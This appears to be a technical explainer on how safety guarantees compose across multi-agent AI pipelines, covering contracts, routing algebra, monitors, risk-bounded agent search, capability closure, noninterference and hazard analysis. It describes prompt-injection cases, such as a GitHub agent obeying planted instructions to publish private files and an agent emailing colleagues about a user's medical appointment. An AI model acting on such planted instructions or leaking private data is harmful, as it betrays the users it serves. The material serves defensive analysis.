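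In the customer pipeline, the writing model's contract might assume that a plan contains one decision and the reason for it. If the planning model sometimes puts two decisions in a plan, the two models' contracts are incompatible, and the writing model's tested failure rate may not apply. The company could have the planning model split such plans, test the writing model on them, or add a program that rejects them.

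In the probabilistic version, component k breaks its guarantee with probability at most δₖ whenever its assumption holds, whatever happened earlier. If the contracts fit together and the first input is acceptable, then

P(every guarantee holds) ≥ (1 − δ₁) × (1 − δ₂) × … × (1 − δₙ) ≥ 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)

If one step's guarantee doesn't fully imply the next step's assumption, the developer has to add the chance that an output satisfies the guarantee but not the assumption.

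Even contracts that fit perfectly can fail if δ is only an average, as with the tool that failed on every document containing a table. So the contract must either state the mix of inputs or give a limit for each kind of input.

An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues propose "robust" contracts, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only in proportion. This is the same idea as a gain, and it requires measuring the size of a violation. That is easy for speeds and distances, but they acknowledge that nobody has a suitable measure for differences in meaning between plans written by language models.

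### Contracts for agents in practice

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) applies contracts to the security checks around an agent. Its contracts also list the details that a component must preserve and the changes it may make. In one example, a policy check approves a payment to a merchant under a nickname, and another program replaces the nickname with a bank account number. An attacker who controls that program can substitute their own account and sign the result. The signature is valid, and each check passes on its own. *CONTINUITY* blocks the payment unless a trusted directory confirms that the account matches the nickname.

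In 2,560 simulated attacks, the full system allowed no harmful actions, while the best incomplete version allowed a harmful action in 65.6% of cases. The full system also completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones to a person. Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, built the tests around the faults the system should stop, and they caution that the results don't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed in the real world. The system can't verify that the directory is correct or that the user asked for the right thing.

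In *Maat*, Elina (2026) describes a commercial system that checks each handoff against written rules, without a language model. In a demonstration, one agent applies a 40% discount when the contract allows only 10%, and the system stops the invoice. Elina tested the system in 522 trials of six simulated workflows, each with 6 to 15 agents.

The system stopped 94 runs, but a manual review found that 35 of those stops were false alarms caused by faults in the checks. An earlier version of the paper had counted many such stops as successes. When Elina counted stops without a confirmed cause as failed work, the system did worse than no checks in four of the six workflows. Among runs that finished or were stopped for a confirmed error, results improved in five workflows and barely changed in the sixth. Developers have to test the rules as well as the agents, because a rule can give the same answer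 every time and always be wrong.

### Assumptions written in plain language

A program can check that a discount is at most 10%, but it can't easily check that a plan reflects what the customer asked for, which may be the assumption that matters most. Elina notes that a false statement passes Maat's checks if it doesn't break a written rule. Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem.

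Part of the solution is to make the assumptions more precise. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that contracts for systems such as self-driving cars define units, time limits, levels of uncertainty and the meaning of each term. A component should also be able to report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess as a fact. The paper suggests using AI models to draft contracts but not to approve them. Other tools can check whether a draft is consistent, and tests can show whether the component follows it. Someone still has to decide whether the formal wording expresses what people meant.

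When assumptions are hard to state formally, the practical choices are to have a human reviewer or a model acting as judge check them. Either one adds a step with its own error rate. Suppose 4% of plans misrepresent the customer's request. If a judge misses 28% of these, the faulty plans that get through make up 1.1% of all plans. If it misses 49%, they make up 2.0%. The same judge had these two miss rates at the beginning and end of Singh and Pawar's pipeline. The company should therefore measure its judge's miss rate at the handoff where the judge will be used, on mistakes that the planning model has actually made.

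## Choosing the safest pipeline among several

The rules described so far give a safety figure for one pipeline, but developers usually have several candidates for each step. With three candidate models for each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible pipelines, too many to test one by one. Routing algorithms avoid checking every path by building paths one link at a time and keeping only the best path found so far to each point. When applied to pipelines, this method sometimes discards the first steps of the safest one.

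### Sobrinho's routing algebra

Sobrinho (2005), in *An Algebraic Theory of Dynamic Network Routing*, worked out when the shortcut is valid. The theory describes a routing problem by three things:

- a set of values that links and paths can have
- an operation ⊕ that combines a link's value with a path's value to give the value of the extended path
- an order that ranks path values from best to worst

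For shortest paths, the values are lengths, ⊕ is addition and smaller is better. For widest paths, the values are capacities, ⊕ is the minimum and larger is better.

Let x ≼ y mean that x is at least as good as y. Two properties matter, and each must hold for every link value l and all path values x and y:

- Monotonicity: x ≼ l ⊕ x. Extending a path never makes its value better.
- Isotonicity: if x ≼ y, then l ⊕ x ≼ l ⊕ y. If one path is at least as good as another, it stays so when the same link extends both.

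Monotonicity ensures convergence, meaning that the routers eventually stop changing their routes. Each router sends its neighbors the path it is using and picks the best of the paths it receives. Suppose two routers each have their own path to a destination, but each ranks the path through the other higher. If both switch at once, each then receives an update showing that the other's path now runs through it, so both switch back. This cycle repeats forever if their messages stay synchronized. Sobrinho proves that monotonicity prevents such endless switching in every network, as long as routers break ties in favor of the path with fewer links.

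Isotonicity ensures that the routers settle on the best paths. A router announces only the path it prefers, so its neighbors can't use one it has dropped. In an isotone algebra, the dropped path would have been no better for them either. Without isotonicity, there is some network in which the routers settle on a path that isn't the best. Sobrinho's earlier paper, *Algebra and algorithms for QoS path computation and hop-by-hop routing* (2002), showed that a generalized version of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths on one computer, gives the best paths exactly when the algebra is isotone.

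The same argument applies to pipelines, even though a pipeline grows forward from the user's request and network paths in this theory grow backward from the destination.

### Which rules are isotone

The additive rule is isotone because adding the same number to two sums doesn't change which is smaller. The multiplicative rule is isotone too, provided no success rate is zero, because a logarithm turns products into sums:

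−ln(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) = (−ln s₁) + (−ln s₂) + … + (−ln sₙ)

A shortest-path program can therefore find the pipeline with the highest product of success rates by using −ln s as the length of each step. The lengths in the customer pipeline add up to about 0.066, which converts back to a risk of 6.4%.

The weakest-link rule is isotone, but not strictly, since extending two paths by the same step can erase the difference between them. For example, as Dynerowicz and Griffin note in *On the Forwarding Paths Produced by Internet Routing Algorithms*, the minimum of 2 and 3 is the same as the minimum of 2 and 4. A search will still find a path with the best possible weakest link, but it may miss others that are equally good.

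When a later step erases a difference between two partial pipelines, it does more damage if a second criterion breaks ties. In an example from APNIC's *Routing on multiple optimality criteria* (2020), routers choose the path with the highest capacity and, among paths of equal capacity, the shortest. One router has a direct route with capacity 10 and length 2, and a detour with capacity 20 and length 5. It chooses the detour and announces only that. Its neighbor reaches it over a link with capacity 10 and length 3, which limits both routes to capacity 10. The neighbor therefore gets a path of length 8, although one of length 5 exists. A developer who ranks partial pipelines by trust label first and failure rate second can make the same mistake, because a later step with a low trust label can give both pipelines the same label after the developer has discarded the one with the lower failure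 rate.

Composite scores can fail even without ties. The Interior Gateway Routing Protocol ranked paths by essentially d + k/b, where d is the delay, b is the capacity and k is a constant. If k is 100, a path with delay 5 and capacity 10 scores 15, and one with delay 12 and capacity 100 scores 13, so the second is better. If a link with delay 1 and capacity 10 extends both, the scores become 16 and 23, and the first is better. The score is monotone, because extending a path adds delay and cannot add capacity. As Sobrinho points out, routers that use it will converge, but not always on the best paths.

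### A monitor that reverses the ranking

Neither property holds for pipelines with monitors. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of the first part of a pipeline, P and Q, and a monitor will inspect its output. P fails on 4% of requests, and the monitor catches nine in ten of those failures. Q fails on 2% of requests, and the monitor catches none of those failures.

| | Alone | With the monitor |
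|---|---|---|
| Prefix P | 4% | 0.4% |
| Prefix Q | 2% | 2% |

Q is better than P on its own, but P is five times better than Q once the monitor is added. This reversal violates isotonicity, so a search that keeps only the best prefix at each stage discards P before evaluating it with the monitor.

Monotonicity fails because adding the monitor lowers P's risk. *Metarouting* (Griffin and Sobrinho, 2005) lists the minimum as non-monotone when smaller values are better, and the guaranteed miss rate of a stack of monitors is such a minimum. A search therefore can't reject a prefix for being over the limit. If the limit is 1%, P exceeds it at 4% but finishes at 0.4%. A search that may reuse components will also keep adding the same monitor, because each copy cuts the calculated risk tenfold, although a second copy may catch nothing new. If the stages come in a fixed order and none can repeat,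 the search still ends, and it needs isotonicity but not monotonicity.

The developer can restore isotonicity by recording two failure rates for each prefix, the first for failures that the monitor usually catches and the second for failures it never catches. P is then (4%, 0%) and Q is (0%, 2%). One prefix beats another only if neither of its rates is higher and at least one is lower. Neither P nor Q beats the other, so the search keeps both. The monitor turns (a, b) into (0.1a, b), which never reverses such a ranking.

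Sobrinho's newer routing protocols use the same idea. In the APNIC example, the router announces both of its routes, because one has more capacity and the other is shorter. *From Non-Optimal Routing Protocols to Routing on Multiple Optimality Criteria* (2022) shows that every ranking contains a partial ranking that is isotone, so the idea can be applied to any ranking. On public data about real networks, routers had to keep surprisingly few candidates, but pipelines with many kinds of failure may need to keep more.

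A prefix can also change how well the next step works. Suppose one planning model fails on 1% of requests but writes terse plans, on which the writing model fails 8% of the time. Another fails on 2% but writes fuller plans, on which the writing model fails 3% of the time. The first planner fails less often on its own, but with the writing model included, the total is up to 9% for the first and up to 5% for the second. The solution is to treat terse and full plans as different points in the graph, each with its own failure rate for the writing model.

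### Limits on cost and risk together

Developers usually care about cost as well as risk. If both add up along the pipeline and each has a limit, the cheapest prefix may leave too little of the risk budget for the remaining steps, so keeping only that prefix is a mistake.

A limit on the weakest step is easy to enforce. As Van Mieghem, Kuipers and colleagues note in *Quality of Service Routing* (2003), an algorithm can delete every link that violates the limit before searching. But finding a path that satisfies two or more additive limits is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and a fast method would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems.

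A small example shows why choosing a pipeline can be hard. Suppose a developer can buy a check for each of four steps, at 3, 5, 6 and 4 cents, and skipping a check adds 0.01 percentage points of risk for each cent saved. The developer can spend at most 9 cents and add at most 0.09 points of risk. The four checks cost 18 cents in total, so the developer must buy checks that cost exactly 9 cents, such as the first and third. Choosing a pipeline therefore means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, and with n steps there are 2ⁿ ways to split the list.

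The worst cases involve numbers with many digits. If costs are whole cents and the budget is modest, an exact search is easy. Let R(v, b) be the lowest risk of any partial pipeline that reaches point v and costs exactly b cents. Then

R(v, b) = min over u of [R(u, b − cost of step u→v) + risk of step u→v]

*Faster Approximation Algorithms for Restricted Shortest Paths in Directed Graphs* (Ashvinkumar, Bernstein and Karczmarz, 2024) traces this method to 1966. The number of updates is proportional to the number of possible steps times the budget, so 300 possible steps and a budget of 50 cents take about 15,000 updates. When costs aren't whole numbers, rounding them gives a path that may go slightly over budget.

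Minimizing a weighted sum of cost and risk is quicker, but it can miss the only acceptable pipeline. Suppose cost and risk are each limited to 10 units, and three pipelines have cost and risk of (1, 12), (12, 1) and (8, 8). Only the third is within both limits, but for any positive weights, at least one of the other two has a lower weighted sum.

The sum still gives a rough guarantee. A pipeline's score is its cost divided by the cost limit plus its risk divided by the risk limit. Any pipeline within both limits scores at most 2, and any pipeline that scores at most 2 has at most twice the allowed cost and twice the allowed risk. *A Deterministic Near-Linear Time Approximation Algorithm for Restricted Shortest Paths* (Ashvinkumar, 2026) starts from this observation and gives an algorithm that exceeds each limit by at most a factor of 1 + ε, for any ε the user chooses, in time nearly proportional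 to the size of the graph. Ashvinkumar developed the algorithm in discussions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and older models, suggesting the central idea while the AI filled in details and removed the need for randomness.

The method scores a path using two imaginary alarm clocks. The path's cost advances one and its risk advances the other, each measured as a share of its limit. Each clock goes off at a random time that averages 1, and the score is the chance that neither goes off. In the simplest version, where each clock goes off at its first random tick, a path that uses exactly both limits and a path that uses twice one limit and none of the other both score e⁻², or 13.5%. If each clock goes off at its second tick instead, with the same average time, the first path scores 16.5% and the second 9.2%. Requiring more ticks makes the alarm times vary less, so the score separates acceptable paths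 from unacceptable ones more sharply.

The proven running time contains a factor of 1/ε⁹, which is a billion for an ε of 10%. Ashvinkumar didn't try to reduce this factor. For a pipeline with a few hundred possible steps, the table of whole cents is more practical. A developer who has promised a risk of at most 1% should search with a stricter limit if the method can overshoot. A limit of 0.9% is strict enough for an overshoot of up to 10%.

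Splitting traffic between pipelines avoids the hard problem. *An approximation notion between P and FPTAS* (2026) has an example with two paths, which we can read as one pipeline that costs 5 cents per request and fails on 1% of requests, and another that costs 1 cent and fails on 5%. If at most 3% of requests may fail, sending half of them to each pipeline meets that limit at an average cost of 3 cents. Algorithms can find the best such mixture in polynomial time. But the limit holds only on average, and half of the customers get a pipeline that fails 5% of the time.

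### Agent graphs

Shabadi and Alur's *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* applies path search to AI agents. Each edge in an agent graph is an agent, and each path is a pipeline. In one example, a system has to plot a country's literacy rates over five decades. One agent can fetch the data from UNESCO, or another can fetch it from the World Bank, and each is paired with an agent that writes the plotting script.

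Each agent's behavior in a run gets a loss, a number that is higher for worse behavior. For a drone, the loss is the negative of its smallest distance to an obstacle. For each run, Shabadi and Alur use the weakest-link rule, which makes the pipeline's loss the highest loss among its agents. They contrast this with the usual practice of adding losses, which suits costs. They also list privacy among the properties for which the maximum is right, but that depends on how privacy is measured. The ε of differential privacy adds up across steps, so its maximum would understate the total.

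Losses vary from run to run, and the goal is to minimize a tail quantile called the value-at-risk. For a risk budget α, this is the smallest number q such that the loss is at most q in at least 1 − α of runs. With a budget of 5%, the loss is at most q in at least 95% of runs.

The tail quantile of a maximum is not the maximum of the tail quantiles. Suppose each of two agents has a loss above 10 in 5% of runs, and their bad runs never coincide. Each agent stays within 10 in 95% of runs, but the pipeline does so in only 90%. To be sure of 95% for the pipeline, the developer has to divide the 5% between the agents. If the shares α₁, …, αₘ add up to α, the union bound gives

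VaR_α(max(R₁, …, Rₘ)) ≤ max(VaR_α₁(R₁), …, VaR_αₘ(Rₘ))

where Rᵢ is the loss of agent i. This holds for any dependence among the losses.

The way the budget is divided affects the bound. Suppose the total is 4% and two agents have these tail quantiles:

| Shares of the budget | First agent's quantile | Second agent's quantile | Bound for the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 2% and 2% | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
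| 3% and 1% | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The first agent has the longer tail, so giving it most of the budget produces the lowest bound.

Comparing prefixes by a single quantile isn't isotone, because adding the same agent to both can reverse their order. Suppose one prefix has a loss of 0 in 96% of runs and 10 in the rest, while another always has a loss of 1. With a budget of 5%, the first has a quantile of 0 and the second has a quantile of 1, so the first looks better. Now add to each an agent that independently has a loss of 10 in 3% of runs and 0 otherwise. The first pipeline then has a loss of at least 10 in almost 7% of runs, so its quantile rises to 10, while the second's stays at 1.

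Shabadi and Alur's algorithm, BucketedVaR, therefore keeps a separate best prefix for each amount of budget spent. It divides α into d equal units and works through the graph from start to finish. If V(v, b) is the lowest bound for reaching point v with budget b, then

V(v, b) = min over u and a ≤ b of max(V(u, a), VaR_(b−a) of the agent from u to v)

The algorithm also stores sample outputs from each prefix it keeps and runs the next agent on them, so it measures each agent's loss on inputs that the prefix itself produces.

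### What the algorithm guarantees

Shabadi and Alur prove two theorems. The first limits how far sampling error can make the reported bound too low. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen pipeline's loss stays within the bound in at least 1 − α − γ of runs, where

γ = |V| × √(ln(2(d + 1)²|V|²/δ) / 2n)

Here |V| is the number of points in the graph and n is the number of samples per estimate. The theorem doesn't require independence, but its guarantee is weak for realistic sample sizes. For a graph of 13 points with 100 budget units, 10,000 samples and a δ of 5%, γ is 0.39. With a 10% budget, the theorem then guarantees only that losses stay within the bound in about 51% of runs. Reducing γ to 0.01 would take about 15 million samples per estimate.

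The formula is so conservative partly because it has to hold for every estimate the algorithm might make. Choosing the pipeline with the lowest measured risk out of many favors those that were lucky in testing. If 16 pipelines all fail 2% of the time and a developer tests each on 500 requests, the one with the best result will typically show about five failures, or 1%. The easiest protection is to test the chosen pipeline again end to end on fresh runs and publish that result.

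By the second theorem, on optimality, the reported bound is at most the best pipeline's quantile at level 1 − α + α²/2 as the numbers of samples and budget units grow. For a 10% budget, the bound is therefore no higher than the best pipeline's 90.5% quantile, whereas a perfect search would reach its 90% quantile. The proof assumes that losses are independent, so the chance that every agent stays within its share of the budget is (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αₘ). This product is at most e^(−α), which is less than 1 − α + α²/2.

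One malicious web page can make several agents misbehave in the same run, so measuring an agent's behavior instead of its success at the task doesn't guarantee independent losses, contrary to what Shabadi and Alur argue. The theorem also assumes that an agent's loss distribution doesn't depend on which agents came before it. The planners with terse and full plans violate this assumption, and in such cases the algorithm may drop the better prefix.

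### Results on navigation tasks

Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on four simulated control tasks, using agents trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. They compared it with a search that tests every path. These are the results for a 10% budget, where 90% of fresh runs should fall within the bound:

| Task | Algorithm's bound | Bound from testing every path | Fresh runs within the algorithm's bound |
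|---|---|---|---|
| DroneNav: fly past obstacles | −0.330 | −0.330 | 89.8% |
| 16-Rooms: cross a grid of rooms | −0.0135 | −0.0135 | 91.2% |
| Fetch: move an object with a robot arm | 0.348 | 0.339 | 90.9% |
| BoxRelay: carry boxes on a limited battery | 176 | 175 | 90.9% |

The algorithm chose the same path as the full search every time. With budgets of 5% and 20%, the share of fresh runs within the bound differed from its target by at most 2.7 percentage points. DroneNav shows why a separate measure of risk is useful. Both routes always reach the goal, so a search for the highest success rate can't distinguish between them, even though one has larger obstacles.

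In 16-Rooms, each path has eight agents, and the algorithm divided the 10% budget very unevenly. The fourth agent got 2.3% and the second got nothing. A share of zero means the bound has to cover the largest loss among that agent's 10,000 samples, but the agent could still do worse. With only five budget units for eight agents, the bounds were poor.

These graphs are too small to show BucketedVaR's main advantage, which is that it needs far fewer agent runs than testing every path in a large graph. 16-Rooms has only 16 paths, so running all eight agents on each path 10,000 times takes 1.28 million agent runs. BucketedVaR needs about 16 million even if it samples each agent only once per budget level. The 16 paths come from four successive choices between two routes. With 20 such choices, there would be over a million paths, and testing them all would take about 420 billion agent runs, compared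 with about 80 million for BucketedVaR.

Shabadi and Alur also tested correlated losses, in an artificial chain where agent i's loss is

Lᵢ = ρC + √(1 − ρ²) × Xᵢ

C is a random number that all the agents share, and Xᵢ is each agent's own random number. The bounds remained reasonable up to a ρ of 0.5, but the correlation between two agents' losses is ρ², so this covers correlations only up to 0.25. When ρ is 1, all the losses are identical and the union bound is far too cautious. For eight agents with equal shares of a 10% budget, it is the 98.75% quantile of the loss, when the 90% quantile would be enough. Correlation can therefore lead the algorithm to choose a worse pipeline, but it can't make the union bound too low.

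A tail quantile doesn't show how bad the remaining runs are. Shabadi and Alur therefore also estimate the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst fraction α of runs. They do this by averaging the algorithm's bounds over all budget levels, and the estimates were close to those from testing every path. But the best path may differ between budget levels, and then the average mixes several pipelines and can be lower than the figure for any one of them.

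Applying the method to language models requires a loss for each agent's behavior. Shabadi and Alur expect this loss will often have to come from human reviewers or a model acting as judge. If the judge misses a violation, the agent's loss is too low, and the search will favor pipelines whose violations the judge tends to miss.

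## Safety properties that belong to no single step

The calculations so far start from a figure or label for each step. Some harms have no such figure, because every step can pass its own test while the pipeline does damage. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An agent followed planted instructions, read files from a private repository and made their contents public. The leak required an agent that could both read private files and publish.

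### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models such combinations with a directed hypergraph. An edge in an ordinary graph leads from one point to another, so it can express that one capability provides a second. A hyperedge leads from a set of capabilities to a new one, and it applies only if the system has every capability in the set. For the GitHub case, the hyperedge is

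{read private files, publish} → {leak private files}

Spera's counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and a single hyperedge, {u₁, u₂} → {f}, where f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't reach f, but two agents with one each can reach it together.

No rule that combines the agents' separate test results can detect this, because a safe pair and an unsafe pair can have the same separate results. Suppose a third agent also has only u₁. All three agents pass their own tests. Joining the two agents that have u₁ is safe, but joining either of them to the agent that has u₂ is not.

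A program can work out what a combination of components can do by computing the combination's closure. It starts with all the components' capabilities, applies every hyperedge whose conditions they meet, adds the resulting capabilities and repeats until nothing new appears. The combination is safe if the closure contains no forbidden capability.

For example, suppose a pipeline has one component that reads web pages, one that reads private files and one that sends messages. A developer has written two rules:

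1. {read web pages} → {receive outsiders' instructions}
2. {receive outsiders' instructions, read private files, send messages} → {leak files on an outsider's orders}

The first round adds outsiders' instructions, and the second adds the leak. Any two of the three components would pass this check, so a developer who tested every pair would still miss the problem. The running time is proportional to the total length of the rules if the program tracks how many of each rule's conditions are still unmet.

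Spera found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of 900 public records of tasks that use several tools. The rate was 47.4% in the ToolBench dataset and 36.5% in TaskBench. These figures count every capability that requires two or more others, such as a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check, so they don't measure danger. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies, and human annotators checked only a tenth of the records.

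Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. The hyperedges are equivalent to "if A and B, then C" rules that logicians have studied for decades, and security researchers have long known that attackers can combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. Spera claims to be new in applying these ideas to AI agents.

Spera also has a commercial interest. The paper lists Spera's affiliation as the company Minerva CQ and mentions a provisional patent on the method. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), contains revenue projections for customer-service AI. Anyone can check the counterexample, so the commercial interest is mainly a reason for caution about the method's practical usefulness.

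### Combining lists instead of scores

Safety does compose in Spera's model, despite the paper's title, if each team lists its component's capabilities instead of reporting only a pass or a fail. The developer can then merge the lists and compute the closure, which gives an exact answer if the lists and rules are complete. Removing a capability never makes a safe combination unsafe, so the developer needs to repeat the check only after adding a component or a rule.

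However, the check is too coarse for some systems. An email assistant has to read private messages and send new ones, so it always has the capabilities for a leak, and forbidding the combination would make it useless. The developer instead has to control which data reaches which recipient, for example with trust and secrecy labels that follow the data through the whole pipeline.

Checking each action separately isn't enough either, as *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues for agents that need authorization for each action. For example, whether an agent may send a message can depend on what it read ten steps earlier.

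*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies attackers who collect individually harmless answers from several agents and combine them outside the system to infer something private. For example, a company's travel agent might reveal that its lawyers are flying to Oslo, while its calendar agent reveals that the chief executive is meeting a shipping firm there. Together, the answers suggest a takeover. The paper proposes that each agent consider what the questioner may be trying to learn, or that the agents discuss a risky question and vote on whether to block it. Both defenses require checking what one person could learn from all the agents together, not just from each answer.

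### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Labels track data that a component reads or copies, but a secret can also have indirect effects that outsiders see, such as a delayed reply. Noninterference is a stricter property, which SRI's *Computer security theory of noninterference* defines as the requirement that nothing one part of a system does can influence what another part later sees. In a deterministic system, this means that deleting all the secret inputs from a run must leave its public outputs unchanged.

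Systems that can respond in several ways to the same input need a different definition. Under generalized noninterference, for any two possible runs there must be a third that has the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second. Whatever the public user sees is then compatible with any secret inputs.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two systems can each have this property and lose it when connected. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) analyzes the example. In a simplified version, two services process secret jobs, and a public user can send them a cancel signal. An idle service may reply "nothing to cancel" or stay silent, while a busy service never gives this reply. With only one service, the reply doesn't show whether there have been any secret jobs, because the service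 may already have finished them. Silence doesn't show this either, because an idle service may stay silent.

Now suppose each service passes its finished jobs to the other. A secret job then circulates forever, and one service is always working on it. If the signal reaches both at once and both reply that there is nothing to cancel, the public user knows that nobody has submitted a secret job.

A malicious program with access to secrets could use this to send messages to the public user. Suppose an idle service replies half the time, and a service on its own finishes jobs so fast that it is always idle when the signal arrives. Each service then leaks nothing by itself. After they are connected, the replies have these probabilities if a circulating job is equally likely to be at either service:

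| Services that reply | No secret job | A secret job |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

McLean estimates that each signal can carry about 0.17 bits of secret information. The exact value for this table is ½ × log₂(5/4), or 0.16 bits. That is enough for a patient attacker to detect a secret job, because at least one of 20 signals gets a double reply 99.7% of the time if there is no secret job, and none ever does if there is one. The two leaks are each zero when measured separately, so their sum, product and maximum are also zero, and none of the three routing rules gives the right answer.

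### Why feedback causes the problem

McLean identifies feedback as the cause. If the second service sent its finished jobs elsewhere instead of back to the first, both could be idle again after a secret job, and a double reply would reveal nothing. McLean proves that connecting systems in one direction preserves generalized noninterference. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, likewise prove that noninterference composes without feedback, and give a method for preserving it with feedback.

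Many agent systems have feedback, unlike pipelines in which every component only passes its output forward. For instance, a reviewer may return a draft to the writing model, or an agent may choose its next tool call after reading the last result. Developers of systems with feedback can't infer that the whole system satisfies noninterference just because each component does.

One option is to require a stronger property of each part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a property called restrictiveness. However systems with this property are connected, the combined system has it too. McLean proposes a simpler property called separability, under which any possible secret activity can occur alongside any possible public activity. Separability is also preserved when systems are connected in a feedback loop, but it doesn't allow public events to affect secret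 ones. For example, a system with separability couldn't record public requests in a log and send that log out on a secret channel.

### Single runs and sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes properties of single runs from properties of sets of runs, which it calls hyperproperties. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a property of single runs, because the record of one run is enough to show whether it broke the rule. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, because whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible.

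This helps explain which guarantees survive when two components are connected. Connecting them removes some of their possible runs, because each now receives only what the other sends. If a component never breaks a rule about single runs, removing runs can't make it do so. But generalized noninterference requires certain runs to exist, so removing runs can destroy it. In McCullough's example, the connection removes all the runs in which both services have finished the secret job.

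In an even simpler example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a later change leaves only the third option, the program reveals the secret every time.

Some properties of sets of runs are more robust. A pipeline's failure rate is a property of a set, since a single request has no failure rate, but adding the step rates still gives a valid upper bound on it. Observational determinism is another example. It requires any two runs that look the same to the public user at the start to keep looking the same. Because it only forbids certain pairs of runs, removing runs can't violate it. However, a language model that varies its public replies at random doesn't satisfy it.

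A rule can also hold for every component and still fail for the pipeline. Suppose the rule forbids writing to the network after reading a file. A component that only reads files can't break it, and neither can one that only writes to the network, but the two together can. To enforce the rule, a monitor has to track the actions of all the components in the order they happen, but it doesn't have to compare different runs.

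### Testing for leaks by comparing runs

Clarkson and Schneider show that if two runs are always enough to reveal a violation of a property, a developer can find violations by checking two copies of the system side by side. For a pipeline, the developer can give both copies the same public inputs but different secrets, then look for differences in the public outputs. This method can't establish generalized noninterference, because two runs are never enough to prove that the required third run is impossible.

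Language models complicate the comparison because their outputs vary by chance. The developer has to compare how often each output occurs, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives almost every text some probability. If the test compared only which outputs are possible, a pipeline that printed the secret 99% of the time and a random text otherwise could pass. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines noninterference for agents in terms of probabilities and limits how much they can leak through runs that never finish.

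Small leaks take many runs to detect. If changing the secret raises the chance of a particular phrase from 10% to 11%, the developer needs about 15,000 runs with each secret for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Passing the test is also evidence only about the secrets and public inputs that the developer tried.

Other leaks are spread over several runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a secret split into k shares, all needed to reconstruct it. If each run outputs one share, no single run reveals the secret, but k runs together do. A limit on each run therefore isn't enough, and the system has to record what it has released across all runs.

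### Accidents in which nothing fails

According to *RL-STPA* (2026), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson attributes accidents to inadequate control of a complex system, not to chains of component failures. Components that all work as designed can still interact dangerously.

One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared while landing in December 1999. Unfolding the legs during the descent probably triggered the touchdown sensors. Such brief signals were normal for the legs, but the software stored the signal, treated it as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 meters above the ground. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the review board could only call this the most probable cause. Engineers had tested the legs with the rest of the system, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, and nobody repeated the test after the wiring was corrected.

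Even if the software failed by not ignoring the early signal, testing it alone against its written requirements wouldn't have revealed the fault, because whether it should ignore that signal depends on how the legs behave. In terms of contracts, the software assumed something the legs didn't guarantee.

A stronger reply to Leveson is that reliable components are still necessary. A lander with a broken engine would have crashed too, and an all-must-hold chain can never be safer than its worst step. The two kinds of risk can be combined:

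P(harm) ≤ P(at least one step fails) + P(harm occurs although no step fails)

In the customer pipeline, the first term is at most 6.5%. The steps' failure rates don't limit the second term, so the company has to measure it on the whole pipeline. Reviewers have to judge what happened to the customer, because every step passes its checks in the cases the second term covers.

### Hazard analysis for language-model agents

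Testing can miss a rare interaction that nobody thought to look for. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions in advance. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of which parts of the system control which others. For each control action, they ask whether it could cause harm if it is missing, if it is present, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or too short a time. They then work out how each harmful case could arise and write rules to prevent it.

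Doshi and colleagues apply the method to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, change events and send email. In their example, a user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. There is no attacker, and each tool does what the agent asks.

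The analysis produces two rules. An email must not contain information that is private to anyone but its recipient, and the agent must email each participant once after every change to an event. An ordinary program outside the agent would check every tool call against both rules.

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a formal model of the agent, written in the Alloy language. Alloy's analysis program searches every possible run up to a chosen length. It quickly found runs that leaked private data when the model had no rules. With the rules in place, it found no leaks, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. The result depends on private data being labelled correctly, and Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

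The search also doesn't establish noninterference, which requires comparing runs. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) explains that Alloy checks each run separately. A colleague who learns that a noon meeting has moved can guess that the user has something else to do at noon, even if the email gives no reason.

*Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to a system in which a language model analyzes hazards, other components check its work, and an export step sends out the report. One hazard it finds is that the system emails a report before the errors the checkers found are resolved. Even if the checkers catch every error and the export step delivers every report, the reader still gets a faulty analysis unless a rule makes the export step wait.

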